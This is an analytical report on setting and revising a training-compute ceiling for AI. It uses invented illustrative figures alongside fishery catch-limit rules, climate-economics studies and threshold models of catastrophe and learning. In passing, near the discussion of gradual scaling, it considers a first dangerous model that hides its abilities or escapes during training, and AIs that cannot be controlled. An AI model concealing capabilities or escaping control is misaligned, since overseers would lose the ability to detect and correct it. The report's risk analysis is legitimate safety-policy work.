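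c = μ − 1.645σ

In the running example, whose figures are invented, μ is 29 and σ is 1.5, so the ceiling is 10^26.53 FLOP. If a study reduced σ to 1.0 without changing the mean, the ceiling would rise by 0.82 orders of magnitude to 10^27.36 FLOP, nearly seven times as much compute. An agency that accepted only a 1% risk would use a multiplier of 2.33 instead of 1.645, and could raise its ceiling by 1.16 orders of magnitude after the same study. The more cautious agency gains more because its margin was larger to begin with.

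American fishery managers have used a rule of this form since the 2011–2012 fishing seasons. The Pacific Fishery Management Council sets catch limits for groundfish, such as rockfish and sole, off the West Coast. Its scientists estimate an overfishing limit for each stock, which is the most that boats can catch without overfishing it, and then reduce that figure by a buffer for scientific uncertainty. The Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Harvest Specifications Impact Analysis for 2027-28 Biennium* (2026) describes the two inputs. One is sigma, the standard deviation of the estimate on a logarithmic scale, which the scientists decide. The other is P* ("P star"), the chance the council will accept that the reduced limit is still above the true overfishing limit. The council chooses P*, but it can't go above 45%. The reduced limit is:

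Catch limit = overfishing limit × e^(−kσ)

Here k is 0.126 if P* is 45% and 0.253 if it is 40%. Taking logarithms of both sides gives the same rule as for the ceiling, a central estimate minus a multiple of the width. The Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Scientific and Statistical Committee Report on New Methodology Informing Sigma Values* (2019) gives the buffers below for a P* of 45%.

| Data on the stock | Sigma in the first year | Buffer in the first year | Buffer in the tenth year |
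|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 0.5 | 6.1% | 10.0% |
| Moderate | 1.0 | 11.8% | 19.0% |
| Limited | 2.0 | 22.2% | 22.2% |

Under this system, better knowledge can allow fishermen a larger catch. After assessing several species of southern shelf rockfish in 2021, scientists could move those species from the bottom category to the middle one. The buffer for the whole group shrank, according to *Harvest Specifications Flexibilities and Adaptive Management in the Groundfish Fishery* (2025), a joint report by staff of the council and the National Marine Fisheries Service.

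### The central estimate can move

The rise of 0.82 in the ceiling assumes that the study leaves the central estimate at 10^29 FLOP, which nobody can know in advance. A study that reduces the standard deviation from 1.5 to 1.0 will typically move the central estimate up or down by about 1.1 orders of magnitude. Under the 5% rule, there is a 23% chance that the central estimate falls by more than 0.82, which would lower the ceiling despite the smaller margin. For example, if the study's estimate of the danger point were 10^26.3 FLOP, the central estimate would fall to 10^27.5 and the ceiling to 10^25.86. The agency would then allow about a fifth as much compute as before the study, even though its estimate had become more precise.

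No study is certain to justify a higher ceiling. The agency's current estimate of the chance that danger begins below the present ceiling should equal the average of the estimates it might reach after the study, weighted by how likely each one is. If some results would lower the estimate, others must raise it. An agency that feels sure a planned study will be reassuring should therefore lower its estimate now. The same goes for a developer who promises that further research will show a higher ceiling to be safe.

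This has happened with a fish called shortspine thornyhead, which scientists assessed in 2023 for the first time in ten years. According to the National Marine Fisheries Service and Pacific Fishery Management Council, the buffer shrank, as it should after a fresh assessment, but the overfishing limit was much lower than before. By 2025 the catch limit was 68% lower than in 2020.

Sablefish is an even clearer case. In the council's analysis for 2027–28, the overfishing limit for 2027 is 14,935 metric tons, down 62% from 39,085 in 2025. The buffer is about 6.5% in both years, so the whole change comes from the central estimate. Some of the drop may reflect a real decline in the stock, but if most of it corrects an earlier error, the 2025 buffer was far too small to cover that error. Other estimates rose, and the limit for quillback rockfish in California went from 2 tons to 13.

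### Only the lower tail matters

If the agency learned for certain that danger begins below 10^30 FLOP, the best ceiling would fall, even though the estimate would be narrower. Ruling out higher thresholds would remove the top quarter of the distribution in the running example and cut the standard deviation from 1.5 to 1.09, almost as much as the study above did. But because the remaining probabilities must add up to 1, each remaining possibility would become about a third more likely, including the possibility that danger begins just above 10^25.

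In the model with a loss L of 100 units for crossing the danger point, the best ceiling c satisfies L × f(c) = 1, where f(c) is the probability density at the ceiling. Ruling out everything above 10^30 multiplies f(c) by 1.34, so the best ceiling falls from 10^25.16 to 10^24.99. An agency that put only the new mean of 28.36 and the new standard deviation of 1.09 into the formula for a normal distribution would instead raise its ceiling to 10^25.42. Under that formula, the risk there would be about 0.4%, but the true risk would be 1.1%.

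Ruling out early danger is much more useful. If the agency learned that danger can't begin below 10^26 FLOP, this would rule out only 2.3% of the distribution and barely change the standard deviation. But the best ceiling would rise to 10^26 FLOP, because the agency could allow all training below that point without risk.

| What the agency learns | Standard deviation | Ceiling with a loss of 100 | Ceiling at 5% risk |
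|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.5 | 10^25.16 | 10^26.53 |
| A study leaves the central estimate at 10^29 | 1.0 | 10^26.28 | 10^27.36 |
| A study lowers the central estimate to 10^27.5 | 1.0 | 10^24.78 | 10^25.86 |
| Danger begins below 10^30 | 1.09 | 10^24.99 | 10^26.33 |
| Danger begins above 10^26 | 1.41 | 10^26.00 | 10^26.80 |

In the table, the smallest reduction in width goes with one of the larger increases in the ceiling. The ceiling should go up if new evidence brings L × f(c) below 1 at the present ceiling, and come down if it brings it above 1. Under a 5% rule, it should go up if the chance of danger below the present ceiling is now less than 5%. A best guess with an error bar is not enough to apply either rule. The agency needs researchers to estimate how likely danger is at low amounts of compute, where they usually have the least evidence.

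### Confidence without accuracy

Experts may report a narrower distribution because they have learned something, or only because they have talked to each other and come to agree. They are overconfident if their distribution is narrower than their errors justify.

Suppose the experts' stated standard deviation falls from 1.5 to 1.0, but they have learned nothing and it should still be 1.5. An agency following the 5% rule would raise its ceiling to 10^27.36, where the true risk is 13.6%. If the agency instead set its ceiling using a loss of 100, it would raise it to 10^26.28 and believe the risk was 0.33%, when it was really 3.5%. It would lose 1.9 units by this mistake, whereas it would gain only 0.8 from the higher ceiling if the narrowing were genuine and the central estimate stayed the same. The agency should therefore make the full increase only if it is at least 70% sure that the narrowing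 is genuine. If it thinks the chance is 50%, the best ceiling is about 10^25.55, a third of the full increase.

Learning can also move an estimate away from the truth, which researchers sometimes call negative learning. An honest study can do this by bad luck. If danger began at 10^26 FLOP, the study in the running example would have a 3% chance of leading the agency to set a ceiling above that point, even though the old ceiling was below it. The study's estimated value of 1.3 units already accounts for such cases.

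It doesn't allow for unnoticed bias. For instance, tests that miss part of what models can do would make the estimate of onset compute too high. If the study overestimated onset compute by a factor of 10, it would lose half its value. If it overestimated by a factor of 20 (1.3 orders of magnitude), the agency would be no better off than without the study.

Repeating a flawed study makes things worse if the agency treats the two studies' errors as independent. Suppose both studies used the same method and made exactly the same error. The agency would think the standard deviation had fallen to 0.80, when it was actually 1.05. The chance of crossing the danger point would be 1.6%, six times what the agency believed. On average, the agency would do worse with both studies than with one, because the second would make it more confident without adding any information.

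Research can improve an estimate by showing that it was too narrow, as fishery scientists found with their own estimates. Until 2019, the Pacific Fishery Management Council used a sigma of 0.36 for its best-studied stocks, based on how much assessments differed in their estimates of past fish numbers. But catch limits depend on the overfishing limit, which scientists have to project forward. When researchers measured how much those projections varied, the council's scientific committee raised sigma to 0.50, which increased the buffer at a P* of 45% from 4.4% to 6.1%. Szumylo (2019), in *Phased in Approaches to Changing Harvest Limits*, expected the new values to lower catch limits for a number of stocks in 2021 and 2022. A proportional correction in the running example would raise the standard deviation from 1.5 to 2.08 and lower the best ceiling to 10^23.94.

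The committee also decided that assessments should be treated as less certain as they get older. Except for stocks with limited data, sigma now grows each year by 7.5% of its starting value until scientists do a new assessment or properly update the old one. Just adding recent catches to the old assessment doesn't reset sigma, and the council's *Terms of Reference for the Groundfish Stock Assessment Review Process for 2027-2028* (2026), still in draft in September, keep that rule.

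A compute agency could copy this. If its estimate aged at the same rate, the best ceiling in the running example would fall by 0.24 orders of magnitude in the first year. The ceiling would also have to fall by nearly half an order of magnitude a year to offset better methods, if MIRI's estimate of their progress is right. The agency would then have to keep doing research just to avoid lowering its ceiling further.

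### How a fixed risk limit can make information look harmful

A rule that allows at most a 5% chance of crossing the danger point is easy to understand, but it can lead to absurd conclusions about the value of research. Suppose there is a 4% chance that danger begins at 10^24 FLOP and a 96% chance that it begins at 10^28, and that a ceiling exactly at the danger point is safe. The rule permits a ceiling of 10^28, because the chance of crossing the danger point is only 4%.

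Now suppose the agency can learn the danger point exactly, for free. Usually it will keep the ceiling at 10^28, but 4% of the time it will have to lower it to 10^24. The average exponent is (0.96 × 28) + (0.04 × 24) = 27.84, which is less than 28. If the agency aims to permit as much compute as its risk limit allows, perfect information makes it worse off and it should decline the information. But the information also removes a 4% risk of catastrophe, which its aim doesn't account for.

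Climate policy has the same problem. An article led by Matthias Schmidt, reprinted in Lorenz's doctoral thesis *Uncertainty & Learning in Global Climate Analysis* (2011), discusses targets such as limiting warming to 2°C. Nobody can guarantee meeting such a target, so in practice it means keeping the chance of missing it below some level, at the lowest cost. In the article's example, the planet's sensitivity to carbon dioxide may be low, medium or high, each with a probability of one third, and governments will accept a 50% chance of missing the target. Without further information, they can choose a policy that works for low and medium sensitivity, because the chance of missing the target is only one third. If they learn the true sensitivity first, they must choose a policy that meets the target at that sensitivity.

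If the policies cost 1, 2 and 6 units (invented figures), governments would pay 2 without the information and an average of 3 with it, so they would be better off without it. This happens whenever the strictest policy is expensive enough. Imperfect information can have the same effect.

Under a fixed limit, how a policy handles one possibility affects how much the others matter. The agency can ignore early danger while its probability is 4%, but must prevent it entirely once it becomes certain. The article traces the discovery of this problem to a 1974 paper by R. A. Blau. Abraham Charnes and William Cooper, who had introduced this kind of rule in 1959, disputed some of the criticism, but a rigorous 1986 analysis confirmed the problem.

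A fixed 5% limit on the chance of crossing the danger point can also become impossible to meet, and the rule doesn't specify what to do then. The largest training run on Epoch AI's list used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If research showed that danger begins at 10^26 FLOP, developers would already have crossed that point, and no ceiling on future runs could bring the chance below 5%.

Limiting the average risk across everything the agency might learn would ensure that information never looks harmful, but this rule is indefensible because it could let the agency permit training runs it knows are dangerous. In the two-point example, the agency could learn that danger begins at 10^24 and still permit 10^28, because the risk would have been zero if it had learned something else.

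The article's solution is to count risk as a cost instead of treating it as a limit. Governments would decide how much extra risk they would accept to save one unit of cost, then choose the policy with the lowest total of costs and risk. The ceiling model already has this form. With L = 100, the agency accepts one more percentage point of risk in exchange for one more order of magnitude of compute.

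In the two-point example, an agency without information gets 28 − 4 = 24 units from a ceiling of 10^28, and the same from a ceiling of 10^24. With perfect information it gets 27.84 on average, so the information is worth 3.84 units. The information has value whenever the loss is greater than 4, the benefit given up by lowering the ceiling from 10^28 to 10^24. If the loss were smaller, the agency would keep the high ceiling even if it knew that danger began at 10^24, so the information would be worth nothing.

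An agency with a risk limit can work out what loss the limit implies and then keep that loss fixed. With a standard deviation of 1.5, a 5% limit implies a loss of 14.5 units. If the standard deviation then falls to 1.0 and the central estimate stays the same, the best ceiling for that loss is 10^27.12. The ceiling rises by 0.59 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.82 if the agency had kept the 5% limit, and the risk falls from 5% to 3%.

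(A fixed loss has a flaw too. If the danger point has already been crossed, it gives the agency no reason to limit how far past it developers go. A loss that grew with the distance would solve this.)

### Why the fishery rule does not carry over

The fishery rule and the compute rule have the same form but use very different numbers. If the compute agency accepted a 45% chance of being wrong, as the council may, its ceiling in the running example would be 10^28.81, which has a net value of about −16 when the loss is 100. If the council accepted only a 5% risk of overfishing, it would have to cut the catch by 56% for its best-studied stocks and by 96% for those with the least data.

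A 45% risk makes sense for fish because mistakes are usually small and reversible. If boats catch slightly more than the true overfishing limit for a year, slightly fewer fish remain, and the council can lower the limit after the next assessment. The National Marine Fisheries Service and Pacific Fishery Management Council note that most of the stocks overfished in 2011 had recovered by 2017. A developer that trained an AI that could not be controlled might have no later chance to correct the mistake.

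The recovery also meant low catch limits for the depleted stocks while they rebuilt, and fishermen say that the fishery is now in crisis. They and the council have discussed raising the maximum P* from 45% to 49.9%. A compute agency would face similar pressure from developers but would have less room to raise its ceiling.

The 45% figure also overstates how often overfishing happens, because boats often catch much less than they are allowed to. In 2024, catches were below half the limit for about three-quarters of the council's stocks and groups of stocks. The ceiling model assumes that somebody will always train up to the ceiling. That assumption is probably closer to the truth for AI than for fishing, because a larger model can give its developer an advantage over competitors.

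Fishery scientists can also measure their own errors. They have assessed many stocks, some of them several times, and can compare the results. That's how they learned that 0.36 was too low. An agency has no such record for the onset compute of a catastrophic capability. It could check experts' forecasts of milder capabilities, but it would have to assume that the experts are equally good at forecasting catastrophic ones.

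American fishery law divides authority in a way that would also suit a compute agency. The council's scientists have sole authority to set the reduced limit. The council can choose how much risk to accept, but it can't tell the scientists to be more certain than they are. If a compute agency did the same, officials who wanted a higher ceiling would have to say openly that they accept more risk.

### What climate economists have paid attention to

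Climate economists have estimated what better scientific knowledge is worth. In *What is the Value of Scientific Knowledge?*, Nordhaus and Popp (1997) used an economic model of global warming to estimate that learning the uncertain quantities a year earlier would be worth $1 billion to $2 billion. In 2015, Chris Hope, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, reached a much larger figure for better information about the transient climate response, which measures how much the planet warms in the short run as carbon dioxide builds up. Cambridge Judge Business School's *The value of climate change research* (2015) says this information could be worth $10 trillion. Cooke et al., in a discussion paper for Resources for the Future, quote the underlying result that roughly halving the range of uncertainty would be worth $10.3 trillion in today's money.

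These figures measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that either is wrong. Nordhaus and Popp estimated the value of one year's head start, while Hope estimated the value of a large reduction in uncertainty. In the ceiling model, halving the standard deviation from 1.5 to 0.75 would be worth 2.0 units, or $2 trillion at the illustrative price of $1 trillion for each order of magnitude of compute. But that price is invented, so the result isn't evidence that research on onset compute is worth nearly as much as Hope estimated for climate research.

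Nordhaus and Popp also found that 75% of the value came from just two uncertainties, the damage from climate change and the cost of reducing emissions. Their counterparts in the ceiling model would be the size of the loss, L, and the benefits of more compute. Settling whether L is 100 or 1,000 was worth much less than a study of the danger point. Even if experts were evenly split between 100 and 80,000, settling L would be worth 1.1 units and the study 2.2. The ranking differs partly because the ceiling model has a single sharp danger point and a very wide distribution over where it is. If compute became harmful more gradually, the size of the harm would matter more.

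Warming is easier to correct than a loss of control over AI because it usually builds up over decades, so governments can tighten their policies as they learn. But some of the damage is permanent. As Lorenz explains, melting lowers the surface of the Greenland ice sheet into warmer air, which melts it faster. Once the ice is thin enough, returning to the old temperature would not save it.

In a later chapter, Lorenz models a threshold of this kind and finds that the prospect of learning about it should change what governments do now only if the information will arrive within a narrow period. Governments can wait for information that arrives before this period and still react in time, but by the end of it they can no longer stay below the threshold. If the information will arrive within the period, governments do better to cut emissions faster at first, so that they can still avoid the threshold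 if the news is bad. The more slowly governments can reduce emissions, the sooner this period begins and the longer it lasts.

Governments can raise a low compute ceiling after a reassuring study, but lowering a high one after an alarming study does nothing about dangerous models that developers have already trained. The case for waiting is therefore strongest when a good study is due soon. If no useful evidence is coming, governments that wait give up the benefits of larger models and learn nothing, so what they already know has to justify keeping the low ceiling.

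## Can the danger point be found by training larger models step by step?

Researchers can study existing models, or developers can train a larger one and see whether it is dangerous. Studying existing models doesn't require anyone to train a larger one, but it doesn't settle what a larger one would do. Training it would show this directly, but a developer who looks for the danger point this way has to cross it to find it. Economists have studied the same problem in pollution and climate policy, where a planner can learn that a level is dangerous only by reaching it.

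### When to stop going higher

In 1994 the economists Yacov Tsur and Amos Zemel analyzed a planner who gains by increasing some stock, such as the greenhouse gases in the atmosphere, but sets off a catastrophe if the stock passes an unknown threshold. The catastrophe follows at once. As long as nothing has happened, the planner therefore knows that every level tried so far is safe. Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, restate the result in a more general form. The planner should go higher as long as:

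Marginal gain > hazard rate × damage

The hazard rate at level c is the probability density that danger begins at c, given that it has not begun below c. In the notation of the ceiling model, it is f(c) / (1 − F(c)). Liski and Salanié assume that the hazard rate never falls as the level rises, so the two sides are equal at a single level. A planner who starts below that level should climb to it and stop.

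A planner who is already above it should normally do nothing. Going higher isn't worth the risk, and going lower would give up benefits without making anyone safer, because the present level is already known to be safe. (The exception is a stock so high that the planner would want to reduce it even if there were no threshold.)

In the running example, whose figures are invented, the central estimate of the danger point is 10^29 FLOP, each order of magnitude of compute is worth 1 unit, and crossing the danger point loses 100. An agency that started low would stop at about 10^25.15 FLOP, almost exactly the ceiling it would set if it could choose only once.

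Suppose the agency knew that every level up to 10^26.7 FLOP was safe. That is about 5 × 10^26, the size of the largest training run on Epoch AI's list. The hazard rate there is 0.088 per order of magnitude, so for a small step higher, the expected loss is about 8.8 units per order of magnitude, against a gain of 1. For a full order of magnitude, the expected loss would be 13.9 units, because the hazard rate keeps rising. The agency should therefore stay at 10^26.7. Retreating to 10^25.15 would give up about 1.5 units and avoid no danger. The agency should go higher only if it thinks the loss from crossing the danger point is below about 11 units instead of 100.

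The agency ends up with a ceiling 35 times higher than it would have chosen at the start, only because developers had already trained larger models that, by luck, were harmless. The higher ceiling is then correct, since nobody gains by banning something known to be harmless. But a developer who expected an agency to reason this way would have an incentive to train a very large model before the ceiling came into force.

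### What a harmless training run shows

A harmless run at 10^26.7 FLOP rules out every lower danger point and makes each remaining possibility about 7% more likely. The chance that danger begins within the next order of magnitude therefore rises from 13.0% to 13.9%, even though the mean of the distribution rises from 29 to 29.2 and the standard deviation falls from 1.5 to 1.33.

The run doesn't change the hazard rate at 10^26.7, because that rate is by definition conditional on all lower levels being safe. A developer who argues that ten harmless runs justify a larger eleventh one is counting the same evidence twice.

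Taking smaller steps doesn't by itself reduce the risk. Ten steps of a tenth of an order of magnitude carry the same total risk, 13.9%, as one step of a full order of magnitude. Small steps would help if the harm grew with how far a run went past the danger point, or if developers could notice a crossing in time to undo it.

Having trained safely so far can justify training larger models if the hazard rate falls as compute rises, which Liski and Salanié rule out by assumption. Suppose experts give a 20% chance to a theory that danger begins around 10^26 FLOP, with a standard deviation of 0.5 orders of magnitude, and an 80% chance to a theory that it begins around 10^31, with a standard deviation of 1. An agency that started low would stop at about 10^24.8. But if developers had already trained safely to 10^27.5, they would have almost disproved the first theory. The expected loss from going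 higher would then be only 0.3 units per order of magnitude, and the agency should let them continue to about 10^28.3. So anyone who cites past safety as a reason to continue needs to explain why danger would have been more likely at the levels already passed than at the next one.

A level also stays safe only while methods stay the same. If methods become three times more efficient each year, as MIRI estimates, a run of 10^26.7 FLOP next year will be equivalent to a run of about 10^27.2 today. An agency that kept its ceiling at 10^26.7 for the year would face a 5.3% chance of crossing the danger point. MIRI gives a similar reason for putting its ceiling below the frontier.

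### When the harm comes later

Everything so far assumes that crossing the danger point is obvious at once. Liski and Salanié think this assumption fits most real cases badly, so their model includes a delay between triggering the catastrophe and its arrival. They compare the planner to a skater on thin ice. The first crack means she has triggered the catastrophe, but the ice may hold for a while, and she can still turn back toward the shore. In their model she can't hear the crack, so she finds out only if the ice breaks.

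A similar delay could occur with AI models. A model might have a dangerous capability that nobody has tried to use yet, or gain one later through enhancements that developers add after training.

Liski and Salanié define the "legacy of the past" as the probability that past steps have already triggered the catastrophe, given that it has not happened yet. If m is the highest level tried so far and p is the probability of having come this far without a catastrophe, then:

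Legacy = 1 − (1 − F(m)) / p

The term 1 − F(m) is the probability that the threshold lies above every level tried. The probability p is larger because it also includes cases where the planner has crossed the threshold but the harm has not yet arrived. If harm arrives without delay, the two are equal and the legacy is zero.

In the running example, suppose the largest training run grew fivefold each year until it reached 10^26.7 FLOP, and harm takes five years on average to appear after a crossing. The legacy is then 5.3%. Before anyone trained a model, the chance that danger began below 10^26.7 FLOP was 6.3%, so the agency has learned very little from years of apparent safety. If harm took one year on average, the legacy would be 3.2%.

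The legacy falls if developers stop increasing training compute and nothing goes wrong. With the five-year delay, five years without incident at 10^26.7 would lower it from 5.3% to 2.0%. Pausing therefore provides evidence only about the compute levels already reached.

How the planner should respond to a high legacy depends on whether she can still reduce the damage. Liski and Salanié compare two levels. One is where she should stop if she were sure that she had triggered nothing so far. The other is the level to aim for if she were sure that a catastrophe was on its way. Their two main results point in opposite directions:

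- If retreating would do little to reduce the damage, the level for a certain catastrophe is the higher one, and a larger legacy should make the planner less cautious. The harm is probably coming anyway, so she should enjoy the benefits while they last. Liski and Salanié call this fatalism.
- If retreating would greatly reduce the damage, the level for a certain catastrophe is the lower one, and a larger legacy should make her more cautious at first. She retreats, waits, and gradually returns as the quiet years make her more confident. The legacy affects how long she stays away but not where she ends up.

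They illustrate both results with a pandemic that might overwhelm the health system. In one simulation, the planner cares mostly about the economy. She lets infections grow from 32 to between 50 and 110, accepting more when the legacy is larger. In the other, she cares mostly about saving lives and starts with 230 infections. She imposes a complete lockdown, then relaxes it until infections return to 230, but doesn't let them rise further.

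The condition for stopping in the fatalistic case combines both concerns:

Marginal gain = D × [(1 − legacy) × hazard rate × damage + legacy × increase in damage]

Here D is the discount factor for later harm, and the increase in damage is how much worse the catastrophe gets with each step up. With an average delay of five years and a discount rate of 3% a year, D is 0.87.

The running example is on the fatalistic side, because crossing the danger point causes a loss of 100 units no matter how much compute developers are using when the harm arrives. But this makes little practical difference. At 10^26.7 FLOP, another small step would be worthwhile only if the agency were at least 87% sure that developers had already crossed the danger point. The legacy is only 5.3%, so the agency should still stay at that level.

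The agency should retreat for a time if the harm depends strongly enough on how advanced the models in use are. With the same legacy, this requires each order of magnitude to add at least 22 units to the harm. But lowering the ceiling on training wouldn't be enough, because the dangerous models would already exist. Developers would have to withdraw them, which is impossible for models they have released openly. This makes the compute problem more like the fatalistic case, so the agency has to be careful before a crossing because it can do little afterward.

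*Acting in the Darkness* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2026) studies a closely related problem. In its model, nobody sees when the stock passes the tipping point. Passing it raises the rate of catastrophe from zero to a constant level, and the planner can slow the stock's growth but can't reduce the stock.

Here survival makes the planner more cautious. Each year without a disaster makes it more likely that the tipping point is still ahead and that there is still something to protect. Guillouet and Martimort call this the Pseudo-Learning Effect. As the stock approaches the highest level at which the tipping point could lie, the planner becomes almost sure that she has passed it, and she goes back to taking whatever benefits her most today.

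In the pandemic example, by contrast, survival leads the planner to relax. The results differ because the pandemic planner can retreat as a precaution against harm that might already have been on its way. When good news arrives, she gives up that precaution and returns to a level she had tried before. Guillouet and Martimort's planner has no such precaution to give up, so good news matters only for the steps ahead.

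In their model, two histories with the same total can also justify different decisions. Survival since the largest training runs reached 10^26.7 FLOP is meaningful evidence if they reached that level several years ago and then stopped growing, but almost no evidence if they reached it last month.

### Learning from real use

Some economists have found that the prospect of learning can justify taking more risk. Guillouet and Martimort mention 2006 work by Karp and Zhang in which expecting better information later can sometimes increase emissions today. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) makes a similar argument about the use of AI across the economy.

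Gans's model has two periods. In the first, society chooses a level of AI adoption from 0 to 1. The benefit and, if AI is harmful, the damage are both proportional to that level. The damage is larger than the benefit, so society would not use AI if it knew that AI was harmful. Society can learn whether AI is harmful only by using it. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out before the second period equals the level of adoption in the first.

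If society can reverse adoption, learning is a reason to adopt AI faster, because a wide rollout reveals any harm quickly and society can then stop. Even a pessimist, who expects AI to do more harm than good on average, may accept a bad first period for the chance of a good second one.

If adoption is irreversible, whatever society adopts in the first period stays in use in the second. Optimists should then adopt less at first than they would if no learning were possible, and wait for good news. Pessimists may still want to adopt a little in order to learn. The table shows how much risk is worth taking in each case, assuming benefits in the second period count 90% as much as those in the first.

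| | Damage is 4 times the benefit | Damage is 100 times the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 25% | 1.0% |
| Learning from use, reversible | 39% | 1.9% |
| Learning from use, irreversible | 29% | 1.2% |

Each figure is the highest probability of harm at which any adoption is worthwhile. The figures follow from the payoffs in Gans's January 2024 draft, although the draft's formula for the reversible case has a minus sign where those payoffs imply a plus. Learning raises the acceptable risk in both cases, but the increase is about three-quarters smaller in the irreversible case.

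The quarter that remains depends on society being able to adopt AI partially. At the limit of 29%, society would adopt at about 40% of full scale, so an irreversible mistake would do only 40% as much harm. A training run can't limit the harm this way, because if a run at a new level crosses the danger point, the full loss follows, even if it was meant as an experiment. When adoption in Gans's model must be either 0 or 1 and can't be reversed, the acceptable risk falls back to 25%, or 1.0%, the same as if learning by doing were impossible.

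The argument for small steps could still hold if a warning came before the harm. Suppose that, after crossing the danger point, developers had some chance of noticing in time to shut the model down without loss. At 10^26.7 FLOP in the running example, they would need to succeed at least 89% of the time for another small step to be worth taking, and about 93% of the time for a full order of magnitude. Optimists and pessimists about gradual scaling disagree largely about how often developers would succeed. People who expect the first dangerous model to fail in obvious and harmless ways should favor small steps with pauses for inspection, while those who expect it to hide its abilities or escape during training should not.

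Gans contrasts learning from use with "lab learning," in which researchers discover harms without any adoption. Lab learning never gives society a reason to adopt faster, and if adoption is irreversible, it gives optimists a reason to wait. According to Gans, the 2023 version of a model by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles examines "beta testing," which can reveal harm without real adoption, and compares the value of such tests to a developer with their value to society.

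Testing before release is a good way to find harms that depend on the number of users, because a developer can keep that number close to zero. It works for setting a ceiling on training only if the model is harmless until release, in which case it turns a risky step into something like lab learning. If the model could do irreversible harm during training or testing, the developer takes the risky step before the tests are finished.

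Another limit of lab learning is that it can find a technology's direct effects but may miss what happens once people change their behavior. Gans gives the example of a social media algorithm that seems harmless in the short term but changes behavior more broadly once in use. The danger from an AI model likewise depends partly on how many people try to misuse it, which no laboratory can reproduce.

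### Learning by waiting

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, reach a more cautious conclusion than Gans because they assume that society learns over time, whether or not it adopts the technology. In their model, a new technology can spread through every sector of the economy. It may lead to a disaster, and if it does, some of the sectors that have adopted it will be unable to give it up.

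As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that there won't be one. For example, suppose they start out believing there is a 50% chance that a disaster will ever happen, and that if it does, it will take five years on average to arrive. After five years without a disaster, the chance falls to 27%, and after ten, to 12%. The best policy is to start with the sectors where the damage would be smallest and expand slowly, speeding up only when a disaster has become unlikely.

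In this model, it is usually best to adopt a faster-growing technology more slowly. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a disaster does more damage when the technology is more capable, so faster growth also makes a disaster worse. When the future benefits are enormous, a short delay sacrifices only a small part of them. As the growth rate approaches the rate at which people discount the future, the best level of adoption falls almost to zero.

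In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people grow more confident as time passes without disaster, by the same arithmetic as the legacy of the past during a pause. The conclusions differ because people in that model are uncertain about a single fact that applies to the whole technology, so a decade without disaster in one sector makes the technology look safer in all the others. In the threshold models, the planner learns from a decade without disaster at one level only about that level and those below it.

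A compute ceiling involves both kinds of uncertainty. If people wonder whether AI systems built with today's methods tend to seek power at all, years of experience with existing models are relevant to larger ones. But if they already accept that some amount of compute is dangerous and want to know how much, experience at 10^26.7 FLOP doesn't show whether 10^27.7 is safe. Raising the ceiling automatically after a certain number of years without incident would make sense only for the first question.

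### Learning first or learning later

Besides finding out where danger begins, developers could use a pause to make larger models less dangerous. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks when a laboratory should do this work. Gan's "ceiling" is a cap on the monthly risk of catastrophe. This report calls it a risk cap to distinguish it from a limit on compute.

In the model, a laboratory divides its computing power among serving customers, making AI more capable, and researching safety. One source of danger is "state hazard", the risk of having an AI system of a given capability in the world, which builds up with every month of use. The other is "step hazard", the risk of advancing to a more capable system, which depends on the size of the advance, not its speed. During a pause, only the state hazard continues. Safety research reduces both hazards, though nobody knows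 how productive it is.

Gan takes most of the important numbers from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. He assumes that, at full speed, AI would take 18 months to go from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts at almost everything, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. He stresses that these numbers are judgments, not estimates, and notes that the median risk in surveys of AI researchers is only 5% to 10%.

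The main comparison involves a 12-month pause in which the laboratory moves its capability research budget to safety. The best time to start the pause depends on whether safety research becomes more productive as models improve, and on how much of what researchers learn from early models applies to later ones.

| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge that still applies at the end | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk if it starts in the best month |
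|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Tripled | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Tripled | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Learning first is therefore best or nearly best in three of the four cases. Waiting helps noticeably only when better models make safety research more productive and early knowledge also goes out of date, and even then it reduces the risk by just three percentage points. Learning early works well because three-quarters of the danger at full speed comes in the last three months, so most of it is still ahead when the laboratory learns. A laboratory that waits too long also has to spend its pause with a dangerous model already running.

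The risk cap can change the best date to start a pause. In the last case in the table, a 12-month pause would satisfy a cap of 0.15 a month on the hazard only if the pause began between months 13.5 and 15.8. An earlier pause would yield too little information about the final models, and a later one would begin after the laboratory had broken the cap. No pause of this kind would satisfy the much stricter cap in Gan's main scenario, about 0.05 a month.

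To meet the stricter cap, the laboratory can spend a year on safety research alone, while its supply of computing power quadruples. It can then repeat its original development path with 12.5% of its computing power instead of 50%, and put the rest into safety. This works if safety research is at least 69% as productive as Gan's central assumption. At 69%, the risk of catastrophe is 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. Below 57%, no policy can meet the cap without delaying some stage of development by more than a year.

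Slowing down without learning can increase the risk. If safety research achieved nothing, the fixed minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety in Gan's example would raise the risk by 5.4 percentage points, because the laboratory would spend longer at every dangerous level. An early 12-month pause would still reduce the risk by 4.7 points, because computing power would keep growing during the pause and the laboratory would then pass through the later levels more quickly. This benefit assumes that moving faster does not itself make each step more dangerous. If it does, a ceiling that let unused chips pile up could be followed by a more dangerous rush when it was lifted.

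Gan's results suggest that safety research could justify another step in the running example. At 10^26.7 FLOP, the expected loss from going higher is 8.8 times the gain, so the research would have to reduce the hazard by a factor of 8.8, or a little more than three halvings. At the productivity Gan assumes, this would take a laboratory that devoted all its computing power to safety about nine months. At half that productivity, it would take a year and a half. Both figures are only illustrative because they combine an invented example with another group's judgments. Nobody has yet measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe.

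## How much do capability evaluations reveal about where danger begins?

Training larger models in small steps is worth the risk only if developers usually notice that a model is dangerous before it does harm. They rely mainly on capability evaluations for this. Testers give a finished model a set of tasks, such as breaking into a simulated company network, and record how many it completes. An agency that sets a compute ceiling has to use that one model's score to estimate how much training compute makes a model dangerous.

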